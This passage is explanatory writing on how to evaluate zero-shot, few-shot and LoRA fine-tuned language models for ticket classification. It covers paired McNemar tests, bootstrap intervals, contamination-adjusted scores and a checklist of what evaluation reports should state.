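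Labels used to choose settings also count toward the number of labels a score depends on. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) trained models on 64 or 128 examples but chose their settings using up to 1,024 more, so a "128-label" score could depend on 1,152 labels. It also left collapsed runs out of the trained models' averages, which makes training look more dependable than it was. In a second experiment with 16 training and 16 validation examples per class, LoRA's results varied strongly between seeds.

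Comparing a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one changes both the model and the setting. The comparison can still be useful to a buyer, because the small model is much cheaper to run. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 labelled pairs nearly matched a 72-billion-weight model prompted with five examples at rating how much fear of immigration a text expressed. But this doesn't show that training beats prompting, because the large model might also have improved with training. Testing both sizes with prompting and with fine-tuning, as Zubiaga and colleagues did, solves this problem.

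Examples and training can also work together. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) fine-tuned small models to find relationships between the people and things named in a text. A model with 360 million weights averaged an F1 of 0.553 when trained and tested without examples, and 0.750 when every training and test prompt included two. The study also tested the models trained with examples on prompts that had none, to see how much of such a gain depends on examples at test time. The shop could add fine-tuning with examples as a fourth setting, particularly if it chooses a small model.

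### A paired test on the 800 clean tickets

The adapter and the four-example prompt answered the same 800 clean tickets, so the shop can compare them ticket by ticket. For this comparison it uses the adapter it plans to deploy, which gets 616 right, or 77%, the same as the average over all six adapters. The prompt gets 544 right, or 68%.

| | Few-shot right | Few-shot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
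| LoRA right | 464 | 152 | 616 |
| LoRA wrong | 80 | 104 | 184 |
| Total | 544 | 256 | 800 |

The two agree in being right or wrong on 568 tickets, which give no information about which is better. On the other 232, LoRA alone is right 152 times and few-shot alone 80 times. If they were equally good, each would win about 116. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b wins for LoRA and c for few-shot, the statistic is

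(b − c)² / (b + c) = (152 − 80)² / (152 + 80) = 5,184 / 232 = 22.3

If the two were equally good, chance would push this above 3.84 one time in twenty, and above 22.3 about twice in a million. The gap of 9 points has a standard error of

√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n = √( 232 − 6.5 ) / 800 ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13 points.

Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of tickets would have given a standard error of 2.2 points, only slightly larger. Pairing helps much more when two systems mostly agree. Suppose two prompts give different results on only 28 of the 800 tickets, with one prompt right on 20 of them and the other on 8. Their scores are 1.5 points apart, less than the standard error of either score, but the paired test has a statistic of 5.1 and detects the difference.

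But a very small probability doesn't mean a large gap. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on 6,000 small tasks and found a highly significant difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The shop should look at the 9 points first, then the 22.3.

McNemar's test also applies only to this adapter and this prompt. The zero-shot score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across rewordings of its prompt. If the four-example score varies as much, the standard error of the gap becomes √(1.9² + 4.1²) = 4.5 points, and the interval runs from about 0 to 18 points. The shop has strong evidence that its adapter beats the prompt the shop wrote, but much weaker evidence that it beats one a colleague would have written. Running ten wordings with the same four examples would narrow the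 interval.

The test assumes that the tickets are independent and that each answer is either right or wrong. When either assumption fails, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap. This means drawing 800 tickets at random from the 800, allowing repeats, calculating the gap, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval. If several tickets come from one customer, the evaluator draws customers instead. Al-Maamari and colleagues used a paired bootstrap on 149 questions to compare a search system built on the original model with one built on the fine-tuned version. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 75.3% to 79.5%, but the interval for that gain included zero. In the same runs, a score for partly matching answers rose from 0.778 to 0.830, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.104, which barely excludes zero.

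### The shop's final table

| Setting | Labels in the prompt or training | All 1,000 test tickets | 800 clean tickets | 500 new tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 62% (55% to 69% over ten wordings) | 61% | Not run |
| Few-shot | 4 | 68% (one wording) | 68% | Not run |
| LoRA | 2,000 | 81% (raised by overlap) | 77% | 73% |

Comparisons should stay within a column. It would be wrong to say that training adds five points because 73% is five more than 68%, since the two figures come from different tickets. If the new tickets are harder, the prompts would score lower on them too. Filling the two empty cells takes only 1,000 replies, and the shop should do it before it decides. Until then, the table supports this conclusion:

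After LoRA training on 2,000 labelled tickets, the model sorted 73% of 500 new tickets correctly (95% interval 69% to 77%), which is the best estimate for next month. On 800 older tickets with no near copy in the training file, it scored 77%, 9 points more (interval 5 to 13) than the same model with four solved tickets in its prompt. The shop tried only one few-shot prompt, so the interval doesn't cover other prompts, and nobody has measured the lead on new tickets. With an instruction alone, the model scored between 55% and 69% depending on the wording. The original LoRA score of 81% is too high because a fifth of the test tickets had near copies in the training file.

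### What a report should state

Alderete and colleagues set a good example for trained models. They report the average score and the standard deviation across seeds at four training set sizes. Their encoders' lead over their decoders shrank from 7.4 points with 4,000 training records to 3.9 with the full set, which results at a single size would not have shown. The table lists what to report for each setting and what to ask when it is missing.

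| Setting | What to state | If it is missing, ask |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The exact model version, its host and the date | Could I test the same model today? |
| | The number of test items and their source | Did every setting get the same items? |
| | The full prompt, the temperature and the limit on reply length | Did some replies stop before the answer? |
| | The scoring rule and the number of unreadable replies | How many "wrong" answers were right but in the wrong form? |
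| | The measure, the kind of average, and the score for always giving the commonest answer | Would a program with one fixed answer do as well? |
| | The standard error, and a paired interval for each gap | Could chance explain the difference? |
| Zero-shot | Whether the instruction includes all the rules | Did the model lack the ability, or only the rule? |
| | The number of wordings, their median and their spread | Is this an ordinary prompt or the best of many? |
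| Few-shot | The examples, their number and their order | Would another order change the score? |
| | How the evaluator chose them, and from how many labels | Is the "4-shot" score really based on hundreds of labels? |
| LoRA | The number and source of the training records | Could training and test items come from the same customer, book or template? |
| | The layers, rank and epochs, and every learning rate tried | Did anyone tune the learning rate, and on which items? |
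| | The average and standard deviation over seeds, with any runs left out | Is this the average run or the best one? |
| | The search for overlap, what it could detect, and the score on clean items | Would the search have found a reworded copy? |
| | The same model's score without the adapter, and a score on new items | What did training add, and does it last? |

A reader who can ask for only one thing should ask for the reply and mark for every item in every setting. With these, anyone can run the paired test, recalculate F1 with either average, and read the replies that the software marked wrong.
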